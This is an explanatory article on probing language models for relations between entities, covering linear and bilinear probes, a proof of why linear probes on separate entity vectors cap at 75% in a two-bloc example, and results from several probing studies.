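# Probing language models for learned relations between entities

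## What does it mean to probe a language model for a relation?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Probing is a way to find out what information the network holds internally while it processes a text. A researcher records the numbers the network computes on the way to its output, then trains a separate, much smaller classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from those numbers alone. The property can be grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun, or it can concern meaning, as relations do. Examples of relations are whether one country is an ally or an enemy of another, whether a beagle is a kind of dog, and who is whose child.

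Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors, one per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Over the next three years, researchers applied the method to translation systems and to vectors that represent whole sentences, mainly because nobody could tell by inspection what the numbers stood for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, still count probes among the most widely used tools in the field.

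### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta used in many probing studies, has 32 layers.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's position to another's. A component called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector they receive and do not replace it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the rule for layer ℓ as

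h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_(ℓ−1) stands for the vectors that enter the layer and h′_ℓ for the same vectors once attention has added its part.

A hidden state, or activation, is the vector that the model holds for one token after one layer. A sentence of ten tokens in a 32-layer model therefore yields 320 hidden states. Attention moves information between tokens, so the hidden state for one token also carries information about others. In a model that generates text from left to right, those can only be earlier tokens. In the sentence "Velmora has imposed sanctions on Ostrand." the hidden state at the full stop can reflect the whole sentence, but the one at "Velmora" cannot reflect the sanctions, which come later.

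After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token. A probe can take its input from any layer, so it does not need this step.

### How researchers build a probe

Belinkov describes the set-up with four components: the original model, its internal representations at some layer, a probing dataset of labeled inputs, and a probe, which is a classifier that maps the representations to the labels. The researcher freezes the original model's weights and trains only the probe.

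The usual choice is a linear probe, whose score for each class is a weighted sum of the hidden state's components:

ŷ = softmax(W h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, W holds one row of weights per class, b holds one constant per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose, unrealistically, that a hidden state has only two components, (2, −1), and that training has produced the weights (−1, 1) for "negative", (0, 0) for "neutral" and (1, −1) for "positive", with all constants at zero. The scores are then −3, 0 and 3, which softmax converts to probabilities of well under 1% for "negative", about 5% for "neutral" and about 95% for "positive". Training adjusts W and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

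A real hidden state might have 4,096 components. A linear probe that sorts such states into three classes has 12,291 adjustable numbers, which is enough to fit accidental features of a small training set. Researchers therefore report accuracy on held-out examples, which they did not use to train the probe.

Diera and Scherp (2026) give a recent example of the whole procedure in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* They drew word pairs from WordNet, a lexical database of English, with 1,000 pairs for each of five classes: synonyms (happy, joyful), antonyms (happy, sad), a more general term (dog, animal), a more specific term (dog, beagle) and unrelated words (dog, table). They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "A and B are connected", and ran the resulting 15,000 inputs through three models, including Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they averaged the vectors over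 all tokens in a sentence to get one vector per sentence. They then trained a linear probe on these vectors, using 80% of the pairs for training and 20% for testing, with no word appearing in both sets.

Averaging over tokens is only one way to decide where to read. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, wanted to catch the relation at the moment when a model is about to name the second entity. They showed the model a sentence with both names blanked out and had it write the completed version. One of their sentences describes a woman as the wife of the actor Jackie Shroff and mother of Tiger Shroff, and the relation to classify is the one between father and son. They recorded the model's activity at the token just before "Tiger". At that point the model has processed the full context but not the second name, so the probe cannot rely on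 that name. (They trained their best probes on the separate contributions of attention components, and not on the complete hidden state.)

The choice of layer, token and probe can change the score, so an accuracy figure describes a particular combination of model, layer, token, probe and dataset. Belinkov writes probing performance as a function of the probe, the original model and the datasets used for each.

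### Entities, relations and signs

An entity is anything a text can name, such as a person, group, country, company, object or concept. A relation is something that holds between two entities, such as "is allied with" or "is part of". Many relations are directed, which means their label can change when the two entities swap places. For example, if Velmora owes money to Ostrand, it does not follow that Ostrand owes money to Velmora. "Shares a border with" is not directed, because if it holds one way, it also holds the other way.

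A signed relation is labeled by its tone: negative for hostile or opposed, positive for friendly or supportive, and neutral for neither. The idea comes from the study of social networks. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026), a review of that field, assigns +1 to ties such as friendship, alliance or trust and −1 to enmity or distrust. *Peer Effects in Signed Networks* (2026), a statistical study of how network members influence one another, combines sign and direction in one table of numbers.

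*Peer Effects in Signed Networks* defines S_ij as −1 if member i has a negative tie to member j, 0 if i has no tie to j, and +1 if i has a positive tie to j. S_ij need not equal S_ji, so 20 countries form 380 ordered pairs.

In that table, zero means that no tie exists. In a text, "neutral" more often means that the two entities have some connection, but not a friendly or hostile one. In a dataset, the label can also cover pairs about which nobody has any information. A probe that separates "neutral" from the other two labels may therefore be detecting quite different things in different studies.

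### A running example

Suppose a researcher invents 20 countries, assigns each of the 380 ordered pairs one of the three labels in roughly equal numbers, and writes a sentence for every pair. In the simplest version there is one wording per label:

| Sentence | Label for the ordered pair |
|---|---|
| Velmora has imposed sanctions on Ostrand. | negative (−1) |
| Kethia has a time zone in common with Dorvale. | neutral (0) |
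| Sarune has sent aid to Belmark. | positive (+1) |

The researcher runs each sentence through a frozen model and keeps one hidden state per sentence, say the one at the full stop after layer 16. This gives 380 labelled vectors. A linear probe trains on 304 of them and predicts the labels of the other 76. With three equally common labels, blind guessing would get about a third right. If four fifths of the pairs were neutral, a probe that always predicted "neutral" would score 80%, so many studies use balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class.

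The countries are invented so that the model cannot have read about them in training. Anything the hidden state contains about Velmora and Ostrand must therefore come from the sentence. This makes the relation between them a stated relation, whereas a stored relation is one that the model learned in training and the prompt leaves out. The example uses one vector for the whole sentence, but other designs take a separate vector for each entity and combine the two. A bilinear probe, for example, combines them by multiplying them through a matrix.

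### Asking the model to fill a blank

A more obvious way to test a model for relations is to have it complete a sentence. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues turned facts of the form (subject, relation, object) into sentences with the object missing. For (Dante, born in, Florence), the model had to supply the last word of "Dante was born in ...". They defined a model as knowing a fact if it predicts the missing word correctly.

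The strongest model tested was the large version of BERT, which Google researchers had introduced the year before. On about 34,000 facts covering 41 relations, its first choice was right 32.3% of the time. It reached 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "is the capital of", but only 24.3% on relations in which both sides can have many partners, such as diplomatic ties. For "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ...", the expected answer was Uganda, but BERT ranked India first and Uganda second. India is a reasonable answer, since a country has diplomatic relations with many others.

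These figures are old and are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the limits of the method remain more relevant. Petroni and colleagues found that rewording a question could raise or lower the score, and they regarded their results as a lower bound on the factual knowledge in the models. They also never blanked out the relation itself, partly because a relation usually takes several tokens to express and partly because it can be worded in so many ways that no single answer is the correct one. A probe avoids this difficulty because the researcher fixes the list of labels in advance.

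The larger difference is in what the two methods measure. A fill-in-the-blank test measures what the model outputs, and a probe measures what someone can extract from its hidden states. The results can diverge sharply. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small model of 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each one followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time, so it was right in exactly half the cases. A linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one; 0.5 is guessing.)

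Villuri and colleagues also examined the scores that the model assigned to YES and NO before it produced an answer. The difference between those scores gave an AUC of 0.89, so most of the information had reached the output stage. The model failed because its scores favoured YES so strongly that the evidence never changed its answer. Shifting the threshold by a single fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. A fair comparison therefore compares the probe with the model's output scores as well as its answer.

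*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of measuring what a model knows about named entities, such as who wrote a book or who married whom. Both measure how often a correct answer outranks an incorrect one, but one ranks answers by the model's output probabilities and the other by a linear classifier on its hidden states. Across three open models, the classifier scored 40% higher on average in relative terms, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Google's Gemma. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The classifier may have done better partly because it was trained on labelled examples, which the output-probability ranking did not use. Even so, a single generated answer looks like a poor guide to what a model's hidden states contain.

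### What a high score is taken to show

Suppose the probe in the running example labels 72 of the 76 held-out pairs correctly, about 95%. People draw conclusions of very different strength from results like this:

1. The label can be recovered from the hidden states.
2. The model has learned the relation.
3. The model uses the relation when it produces its output.

Belinkov found that the literature often slides between such readings, with words like "quality", "readability" and "usability" standing in for precise definitions.

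If the held-out test was sound, it follows almost directly from a high score that the label is recoverable. This is a modest claim, because anyone who noticed the word "sanctions" in the sentences could recover the label without a language model. However, Barez and colleagues consider it an inappropriate use of probing to conclude from a low score that a property is absent, because a different probe might have found it.

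The model has learned the relation if its hidden states distinguish whether Velmora and Ostrand are hostile, and not just whether a sentence uses the vocabulary that tends to accompany hostility. This distinction should hold when the wording and names change. If the relation is directed, the hidden states should also distinguish "Velmora sanctioned Ostrand" from "Ostrand sanctioned Velmora", although both sentences contain the same words. A score of 95% on sentences with one fixed wording per label does not show whether the model would pass any of these tests.

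The claim about use concerns the model's behaviour. Suppose the prompt goes on to ask whether Velmora is likely to invite Ostrand to a summit. The model might answer using the same information that the probe found, or it might use something else. Hidden states can contain what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing, which a probe would still find even though no later layer uses it. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to intervene by changing the hidden state and checking whether the answer about the summit changes too.

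## Which kinds of probe can represent a relation between two entities?

A probe can miss a relation because the hidden states lack the information or because the probe's form cannot express the relation. The second problem is more serious for relations than for properties of single words. Whether Velmora and Ostrand are hostile depends on the two countries together, but some of the most common probes score each country separately and add the scores. Before training a probe, a researcher has to decide which hidden states to read, how to combine the vectors for the two entities, and how flexible to make the classifier.

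### Which token and which layer

Many names span several tokens, so a researcher who wants one vector per entity has to pick a token or take an average. Researchers often choose the last token of the name, which is the first position at which a left-to-right model has processed the whole name. Earlier studies that Popovič and Färber review found that information about the entity gathers there in the middle to late layers.

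In *Exploring Neural Entity Representations for Semantic Information*, Runge and Hovy (2020) ran the first 512 words of an entity's Wikipedia page through BERT and averaged the final layer over all tokens. In their first trials, this worked better than using the special token that BERT places at the start of a text. Averaging can lose the direction of a relation. If every word had one fixed vector, "Velmora sanctioned Ostrand" and "Ostrand sanctioned Velmora" would have the same average. Hidden states also reflect the surrounding words, so their averages can differ between the two sentences, but only to the extent that the states encode word order.

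The position just before the second entity can be much more informative about a relation than the first entity alone. Popovič and Färber trained linear probes to choose among five relations, where guessing would give 20% accuracy, using five training examples of each. Across four models, probes on the complete hidden states at that position reached 75% to 87%, and probes on the separate contributions of attention components reached about 90% to 91%. When the probes were given only what attention had carried over from the last token of the first entity, accuracy fell to between 60% and 74%, so much of the evidence about the relation came from other words in the sentence.

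The best layer varies, so researchers usually train one probe per layer. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision? (2026)*, a study of how models keep track of directions in space, accuracy for one 28-layer model rose until layer 20 and then declined. A researcher who reports only the best layer should choose it using data outside the test set, because the highest of 28 noisy scores tends to be too high.

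### Ways to join two entity vectors

Let x be the vector for the first entity and y the vector for the second. The table lists four common ways to turn them into a score for one class. The probe learns the weights in a, b, w and W, and d is a constant.

| Method | Score for one class | Effect of swapping the entities |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation (x followed by y) | a·x + b·y + d | can change the score |
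| Difference | a·(x − y) + d | reverses the sign of the first part |
| Element-wise product | Σ_k w_k x_k y_k + d | never changes the score |
| Bilinear form | xᵀWy + d | can change the score |

The difference is a special case of concatenation, with b = −a. The element-wise product is a special case of the bilinear form, in which each component of x is multiplied only by the matching component of y. The full bilinear form, xᵀWy, is the sum of W_kl x_k y_l over all k and l, so every component of x can interact with every component of y.

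Runge and Hovy concatenated the two entities' vectors, x and y, with their difference x − y and their element-wise product, and gave the result to a linear classifier. Only the product lets such a classifier respond to the combination of the two entities rather than to each one separately.

The element-wise product has a weakness, which is that it depends on the coordinates in which a model happens to store its information. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that, under certain conditions, two models with identical outputs have final hidden states that differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. They argue that a type of probe should work equally well before and after such a change. A change of coordinates turns products of matching components into products of unmatched ones, which the element-wise method leaves out and a full bilinear form includes.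 (The proof covers only the last layer, and many probes read from the middle of the model.)

Written out for three classes, softmax is:

P(c) = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_−) + exp(z_0) + exp(z_+)]

Here z_c is the score for class c, where c is negative (−), neutral (0) or positive (+). The probe predicts the class with the highest score. Every method in the table uses the same formula.

### Why adding two separate scores fails

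Suppose that the 20 invented countries now form two blocs of ten, A and B, with friendly relations inside each bloc and hostile relations across. This gives 180 friendly ordered pairs and 200 hostile ones. A linear probe on concatenated vectors prefers "positive" to "negative" when z_+ − z_− is above zero. Each of those scores is a part for the first country, a part for the second and a constant, so their difference has the same form:

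s(i, j) = f(i) + g(j) + d

Assume for the moment that all members of a bloc share the same values of f and g. Moving a fixed amount from f or g into d leaves every score unchanged, so one can choose the values such that f(A) + f(B) = 0 and g(A) + g(B) = 0. To label all pairs correctly, the probe must then satisfy four inequalities:

- f(A) + g(A) + d > 0
- f(B) + g(B) + d > 0
- f(A) + g(B) + d < 0
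- f(B) + g(A) + d < 0

Adding the first two inequalities gives 2d > 0 and adding the last two gives 2d < 0, so no choice of weights can satisfy all of them.

The probe can classify three of the four combinations correctly. With f(A) = g(A) = 1, f(B) = g(B) = −1 and d = −1, the scores are 1 for pairs within A, −1 for pairs across the blocs in either order, and −3 for pairs within B. The probe misclassifies only the friendships within B, so its accuracy is 75% when the four combinations are equally common. Giving each country its own vector does not help, because for any two first entities from different blocs and any two second entities from different blocs, the same contradiction forces at least one error among the four pairs. In the 20-country example, balanced accuracy therefore cannot exceed 75%.

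A trained linear probe often scores below this 75% ceiling. Lee and Kondor hid two values, each +1 or −1, in a 64-component vector and trained probes to detect whether the two were equal, which is another form of the two-bloc problem. The linear probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.501, while a probe that could also use products of components reached 1.000. The linear probe scored 50% rather than 75% because training fits probabilities and does not directly maximize the number of correct answers. Neither value predicts the label by itself, so the best-fitting linear probe gives both a weight of about zero.

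The same limit has affected published results on real words. In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) examined classifiers that decide whether one word implies another, as "cat" implies "animal". The input was a pair of word vectors, x and y, built from Wikipedia and combined by concatenation or subtraction. They pointed out that a linear classifier has no term that multiplies x by y, and so "has no way of knowing if x and y are even related". It can learn only that "animal" looks like a typical category and "cat" like a typical member of one.

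To test this, Levy and colleagues recombined correct pairs into wrong ones, such as "banana" with "animal". The classifiers accepted wrong pairs at about 0.935 times the rate at which they accepted correct ones. At that ratio, a classifier that recognised 80% of the true pairs would also accept about 75% of the false ones. In four of the five datasets, a classifier that saw only the second word had an F1 score within 0.05 of the best classifier that could use both words. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predictions of a class that are right with the share of the class's members that the classifier finds.

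### What a bilinear probe adds

A probe that computes xᵀWy from the hidden states x and y of countries i and j can represent the two-bloc case. If each country in bloc A has the value u = +1 and each in bloc B has u = −1, the product u_i·u_j is +1 for every friendly pair and −1 for every hostile pair. If the weighted sum v·x recovers u from a country's hidden state, setting W = vvᵀ gives xᵀWy = (v·x)(v·y) = u_i·u_j.

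Countries outside both blocs can have u = 0, which makes every product that involves them zero. To get three classes, let s = u_i·u_j and use s as the score for "positive", −s for "negative" and a constant 0.5 for "neutral":

| Pair | s | Negative score | Neutral score | Positive score | Probabilities (negative, neutral, positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bloc | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 8%, 35%, 57% |
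| Opposite blocs | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 57%, 35%, 8% |
| At least one unaligned | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 27%, 45%, 27% |

The correct class has the highest score in every row. Any constant between 0 and 1 would work for "neutral". The probabilities are close together only because the scores are small. Multiplying all the scores by four raises the probability of the correct class to 88% for aligned pairs and 79% for the others, and training would move the scores in that direction.

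This W gives the same score in both orders, so it can represent friendship between blocs but not which one owes or sanctions the other. Other matrices can represent direction. For example, if x = (1, 0), y = (0, 1), and W's only nonzero entry is a 1 in its first row and second column, then xᵀWy = 1 but yᵀWx = 0.

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers (2026)* reports that a bilinear probe can use two entities' learned vectors to predict, with 81.1% accuracy, whether they stand in a given relation. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing (2025)* looks for bilinear structure in models trained on family trees.

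A bilinear probe can still fail if the vectors do not contain the information it needs. When Levy and colleagues added the missing x·y term to their classifiers, the ratio of wrongly accepted to correctly accepted pairs fell from 0.935 to 0.618, but overall performance hardly improved. They suspected that vectors for single words may lack the necessary information.

### When the model has already combined the entities

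The 75% limit applies only to linear probes that receive a separate vector for each entity. At the full stop of "Velmora has imposed sanctions on Ostrand." the model has processed both names, and its layers can multiply and compare their representations. If one direction in that hidden state already encodes something like u_i·u_j, a linear probe can read it with a weighted sum. The linear probe that Diera and Scherp trained on whole-sentence vectors and the one in the running example both receive a single vector that covers both entities.

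The two designs therefore support different conclusions. If a linear probe succeeds on the state at the full stop, in a test where no single word predicts the label, the model must have combined the two countries, because the probe could not have done so. If a bilinear probe succeeds on separate vectors for Velmora and Ostrand, the model may represent only each country's bloc. That is still informative, but the probe compared the blocs, and the model may never do so.

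### Too weak or too strong

A more powerful probe, such as a small neural network with a hidden layer, might avoid the problem. For the two blocs (leaving out unaligned countries), two hidden units are enough. One computes u_i + u_j and replaces negative results with zero, and the other does the same for −(u_i + u_j). Their outputs add up to 2 for countries in the same bloc and 0 for countries in different blocs, so subtracting 1 gives the correct sign. This probe receives only the concatenated vectors and computes the relation itself.

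A more expressive probe's success is harder to interpret. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves its input. They compared probes trained to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe got 89.0% right and a network with one hidden layer got 92.3%, but the network was also much better at memorising arbitrary answers for individual words (93.0% against 82.4%). Its three-point lead on the grammatical task is therefore weak evidence about what the language model had encoded.

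A probe can also be too restricted. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) warn in *DIRECTPROBE* that linear probes can misjudge a representation whose classes have curved boundaries. They grouped word vectors into as few separable clusters as their method could find, with each cluster containing only one part of speech. For four of five models, 17 clusters were enough, one for each label, so straight boundaries could separate the labels. The fifth model, the large version of RoBERTa, needed 1,487 clusters. But a linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of that model's training examples, so the practical difference was small.

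The choice of probe sometimes makes little difference. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, non-linear probes raised overall accuracy but left the comparison between models and the pattern across layers unchanged. Such agreement is reassuring for comparing models or layers, but it does not help in the two-bloc case, where a linear probe on separate entity vectors cannot express the answer.

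Bilinear probes lie between these extremes but can be very large. For vectors with 4,096 components, a three-class linear probe on concatenated vectors has 24,579 parameters. A full bilinear probe has about 50 million, far too many for 380 pairs. Limiting W to a simple form such as abᵀ reduces this to 8,192 weights per class, because the probe then multiplies two weighted sums, (a·x)(b·y).

Lee and Kondor tested a similar restriction on the agreement between subject and verb in English, where two words match if both are singular or both are plural. They used three small models from the open Pythia family. First they trained 30 simple linear probes for properties of single words and applied them to the subject and the verb, which gave 60 scores per pair. Then they compared ways of combining those scores:

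| Method | AUC across the three models |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the scores | 0.73–0.76 |
| All products of two scores | 0.82–0.87 |
| One product of two weighted sums | 0.90–0.96 |

The second method could represent everything the third could, but it fitted its training data almost perfectly and did worse on new pairs. Linear and full bilinear probes on the complete hidden states scored 20 to 32 points lower than the single product. So a low score from a large bilinear probe may be due to too little training data.

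### A bilinear probe for relations between words

In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) applied a bilinear probe to six relations between nouns, with "unrelated" as a seventh class. For each class r, the probe learned a matrix W_r and computed the score xᵀW_r y, then turned the seven scores into probabilities with softmax.

They chose this form partly for its geometric meaning. If the first word is fixed as "robin", the vector W_rᵀx defines a direction, and the score of any second word is its inner product with that direction. A flat boundary separates the words that score above zero from those that score below. If the model organises its space by relation, the more general terms for "robin" should lie together in one region and the parts of a robin in another. Changing the first word turns the boundary. A linear probe on concatenated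 vectors cannot turn the boundary, because it applies the same direction b to the second word whatever the first word is.

The nouns came from SemCor, a collection of American texts in which annotators had marked the sense of each word, and the relations between senses came from WordNet. The two words in a pair always came from different sentences. For each of four rounds of testing, the researchers held out a quarter of the vocabulary, so no test word had appeared in training in any form. They repeated all four rounds ten times with new divisions of the vocabulary.

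They compared vectors from the final layers of three language models with vectors from fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The models were Llama 3.1 8B; ModernBERT-large, which predicts masked words; and LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model that generates text by filling in masked words over several steps. An identical probe trained on random vectors could learn only how common each label was, so they subtracted its F1 from the F1 of each probe. A result of zero means that the model's vectors added nothing.

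| Second word's relation to the first | Example | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More general term | robin, bird | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| More specific term | bird, robin | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Whole | leg, body | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Part | body, leg | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Synonym | coach, bus | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Antonym | day, night | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
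| Unrelated | (random pairs) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

The probes were best at recognising that two words had no relation. For actual relations, no model's F1 exceeded that of random vectors by more than 0.27. Llama's F1 for more general terms was 0.49, but random vectors scored almost half of that.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the probes' answers were consistent with the logic of the relations. In one test they swapped the two words and counted a success only if the probe was right both ways, for example "more general" for robin and bird and "more specific" for bird and robin. Llama's best score, again net of random vectors, was 0.18, and for wholes and parts it was 0.07. Another test used chains of links, such as a robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, so a robin is an animal. They had trained the probes only on direct links. Llama's score stayed above 0.10 for chains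 of two to six links and fell below zero at nine.

Finally, the researchers removed either the word itself or its context from the vectors and trained new probes. For more general terms, Llama lost 0.17 without the word and 0.06 without the correct context. ModernBERT depended more on context, losing 0.11 without the word and 0.15 without the correct context.

The models may have learned these relations despite the low scores. With 4,096 components and seven classes, the probe has about 117 million weights, but the 95,066 antonym pairs in the data were occurrences of only 137 distinct pairs of word senses. The probe had to generalise from some of these to entirely new words. The two words were also in separate sentences, so no hidden state could reflect both. The study therefore measures how far a single word's vector determines its relations to other words. A model that reads both words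 in one prompt may distinguish the relations much better.

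## How accurately do probes tell kinds of relation apart?

Probes tell relations apart much more accurately when the model reads both entities in one prompt. Diera and Scherp trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B with five possible labels, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Their best probes recognised 98% of antonym pairs but only 74% of synonym pairs. Popovič and Färber found that accuracy varied even more among relations such as "constellation" and "part of".

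The models in these experiments have between 14 million and 70 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. They are far smaller than the strongest models of late 2026. Scores generally rose with size within this range, so larger models may well do better.

### Five kinds of word pair

The table gives the share of test items in each of Diera and Scherp's five classes that the probe labelled correctly at the best layer.

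| Second word's relation to the first | Pythia (70 million) | GPT-2 (124 million) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 49% | 54% | 74% |
| Antonym | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| More general term | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| More specific term | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| None (random pair) | 55% | 68% | 93% |

The researchers used the test items to pick the best layer for each row, and that layer can differ between rows, so the scores in a column may come from different probes. Averaged over all layers, Llama's scores were 2 to 9 points lower.

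Diera and Scherp conclude that synonyms are the hardest class in every model. This is doubtful for Llama. Scores for synonyms and more general terms are only one point apart at the best layer, and the average over layers is lower for more general terms (66%) than for synonyms (72%). The stated margins of error, about 3 points for these two classes, may also be too small. They match what 600 independent test sentences per class would give, but each word pair appears in three sentences, so there are only about 200 separate pairs.

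The high score for antonyms is more robust. It is also notable, because antonyms such as "happy" and "sad" occur in much the same contexts, which makes them hard to separate from synonyms by similarity alone. Diera and Scherp compared words by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the middle layers of all three models, this measure hardly distinguished synonyms from antonyms, but the probes could tell them apart. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the researchers measured similarity without the sentences they used for the probes.

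Part of speech may have helped the probes. Cao and colleagues restricted their study to nouns because only nouns have all six relations they tested. Diera and Scherp also included verbs (23% of their data) and adjectives (11%). WordNet lists opposites for adjectives but not broader terms, so a probe that detects adjectives can rule out some labels. A text baseline would show how much such cues help.

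Accuracy also depended on wording. When Diera and Scherp tested the Llama probes on a new sentence, "A occurs with B", accuracy averaged over layers fell by 25 percentage points. It fell by 17 points when they used just the two words. The best layer still reached at least 74% either way, compared with 84% on the original sentences. They infer that the information is still present but the probes' weights no longer fit it well. That is plausible, but picking the best layer after seeing the results makes the loss look smaller than it would be for a probe whose layer was chosen in advance.

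### Changing the features a probe relies on

Diera and Scherp also examined how the evidence for each relation is distributed. A single component of a hidden state usually responds to many unrelated things, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the hidden state as a combination of features from a much larger set, here 32,768. Only a few features are active at once, and each is meant to stand for something more specific.

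For each relation, they trained a probe on these features and selected the ones with the largest weights: 256 for Llama and 296 for the two smaller models, which is less than 1% of the set. They then made two kinds of change. To test whether the features were enough to produce a relation's label, they added them to the representation of a random pair, such as dog and table. To test whether the probe needed them, they set them to zero for pairs that did have the relation. In both cases they recomputed the probe's margin,

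m = z_t − max z_c

where z_t is the probe's score for the relation being tested and the maximum runs over the other three relations. The margin leaves out the "random" class. The results for Llama were:

| Relation | Random pairs that switched to this label (net) | Pairs that lost this label |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 66% | 24% |
| Antonym | 79% | 62% |
| More general term | 69% | 35% |
| More specific term | 75% | 41% |

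In the smaller models, no more than 25% of random pairs switched and no more than 21% of related pairs lost their label.

These are effects on the probe. The language model has already produced the hidden state, and Diera and Scherp did not check, or claim, that the changes would alter its next word. Changing the features with the largest weights will almost inevitably change a linear probe's score. As a control, they changed the same number of random features, which had less than a tenth of the effect, but most random features have smaller weights. A switch also doesn't mean that the probe took dog and table for antonyms, because "random" was not among the options when they counted switches.

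Removing 256 features changed the Llama probe's label from correct to incorrect for 62% of antonym pairs but only 24% of synonym pairs, so the evidence for synonymy seems to be spread over more features. Finding out whether the model uses any of this evidence requires interventions that measure its output.

### Sixteen relations in ordinary sentences

Popovič and Färber worked with relations between named entities, and with sentences that people had written for other purposes. They took their probe's input from attention, which consists of many units called heads that operate in parallel. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them. Each head assigns a weight to every token up to the current one, combines information from those tokens accordingly, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. For head h at position t, the contribution is

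Δ_h(t) = O_h Σ_j a_h(t, j) v_h(j)

where a_h(t, j) is the weight on token j, v_h(j) is a vector that the head computes from that token's hidden state, and O_h is a matrix that converts the sum into the format of a hidden state.

A complete hidden state is the sum of all these contributions, so some can cancel out. Keeping them separate preserves the detail but yields about 4.2 million numbers per prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. For each relation, Popovič and Färber selected the 3,000 numbers that best ranked its training examples above those of the other relations, then trained a linear probe on them.

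With five relations and five examples of each, the separate contributions did better than the combined attention output. With one example of each, they did worse, scoring 43% against 59% on Llama 3.1 8B. A likely reason is that the selection step lets through more useless numbers when there are fewer examples. With one example per relation, a number that carries no information has a one-in-five chance of being highest for the right example, so hundreds of thousands of useless numbers would pass. With five, the chance of being higher for all five right examples than for the other 20 is about 1 in 53,000, so only about 80 would pass.

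In an ordinary sentence, the words that express the relation may come after the second name, too late for the probe to use them. The fill-in-the-blanks prompt solves this problem by showing the model the sentence without the names before the model writes the full version.

The sentences came from FewRel, a dataset for training systems to recognise relations from a few examples. An accuracy of about 91% on five relations is good for a linear probe, but Popovič and Färber note that purpose-built classifiers have exceeded 97% on a less simplified version of the task.

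They then made the test harder by using all 16 relations in their part of the dataset, again with five examples each. They also added sentences in which the two entities appear in the opposite order. Guessing would now be right about 6% of the time. Across the four models, average F1 was between 0.67 and 0.72. The averages conceal large differences, as these results for Llama 3.1 8B show:

| Relation | Possible second entities | Average number of relations linking a pair | F1 |
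|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation (of a star) | 88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Voice type (of a singer) | 96 | 1.01 | 0.91 |
| Crosses (a bridge and a river) | 15,572 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| Sport | 2,170 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Follows (in a series) | 1,706,612 | 1.94 | 0.70 |
| Member of | 79,764 | 1.10 | 0.64 |
| Child | 1,216,423 | 2.00 | 0.48 |
| Mother | 371,609 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| Spouse | 826,642 | 2.03 | 0.41 |
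| Part of | 576,931 | 1.66 | 0.40 |

Of the 16 relations, seven scored above 0.80 and four below 0.50. The same four were at the bottom in every model.

### What makes a relation hard to recognise

The two middle columns of the table come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and each partly predicts the scores. Popovič and Färber found that probes falsely identified a relation more often when it allowed many different second entities, and when pairs with that relation tended to be linked in other ways too. Family relations show the second pattern. If Anna is Ben's mother, then Ben is Anna's child, so a probe has to distinguish the two relations by the order of the entities. "Part of" is hard for another reason, which is that it can describe an island in a group, a chapter in a book or a battle in a war.

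Probes also tended to do better on relations whose example sentences used similar words, and on relations for which the probe drew its evidence from fewer attention heads.

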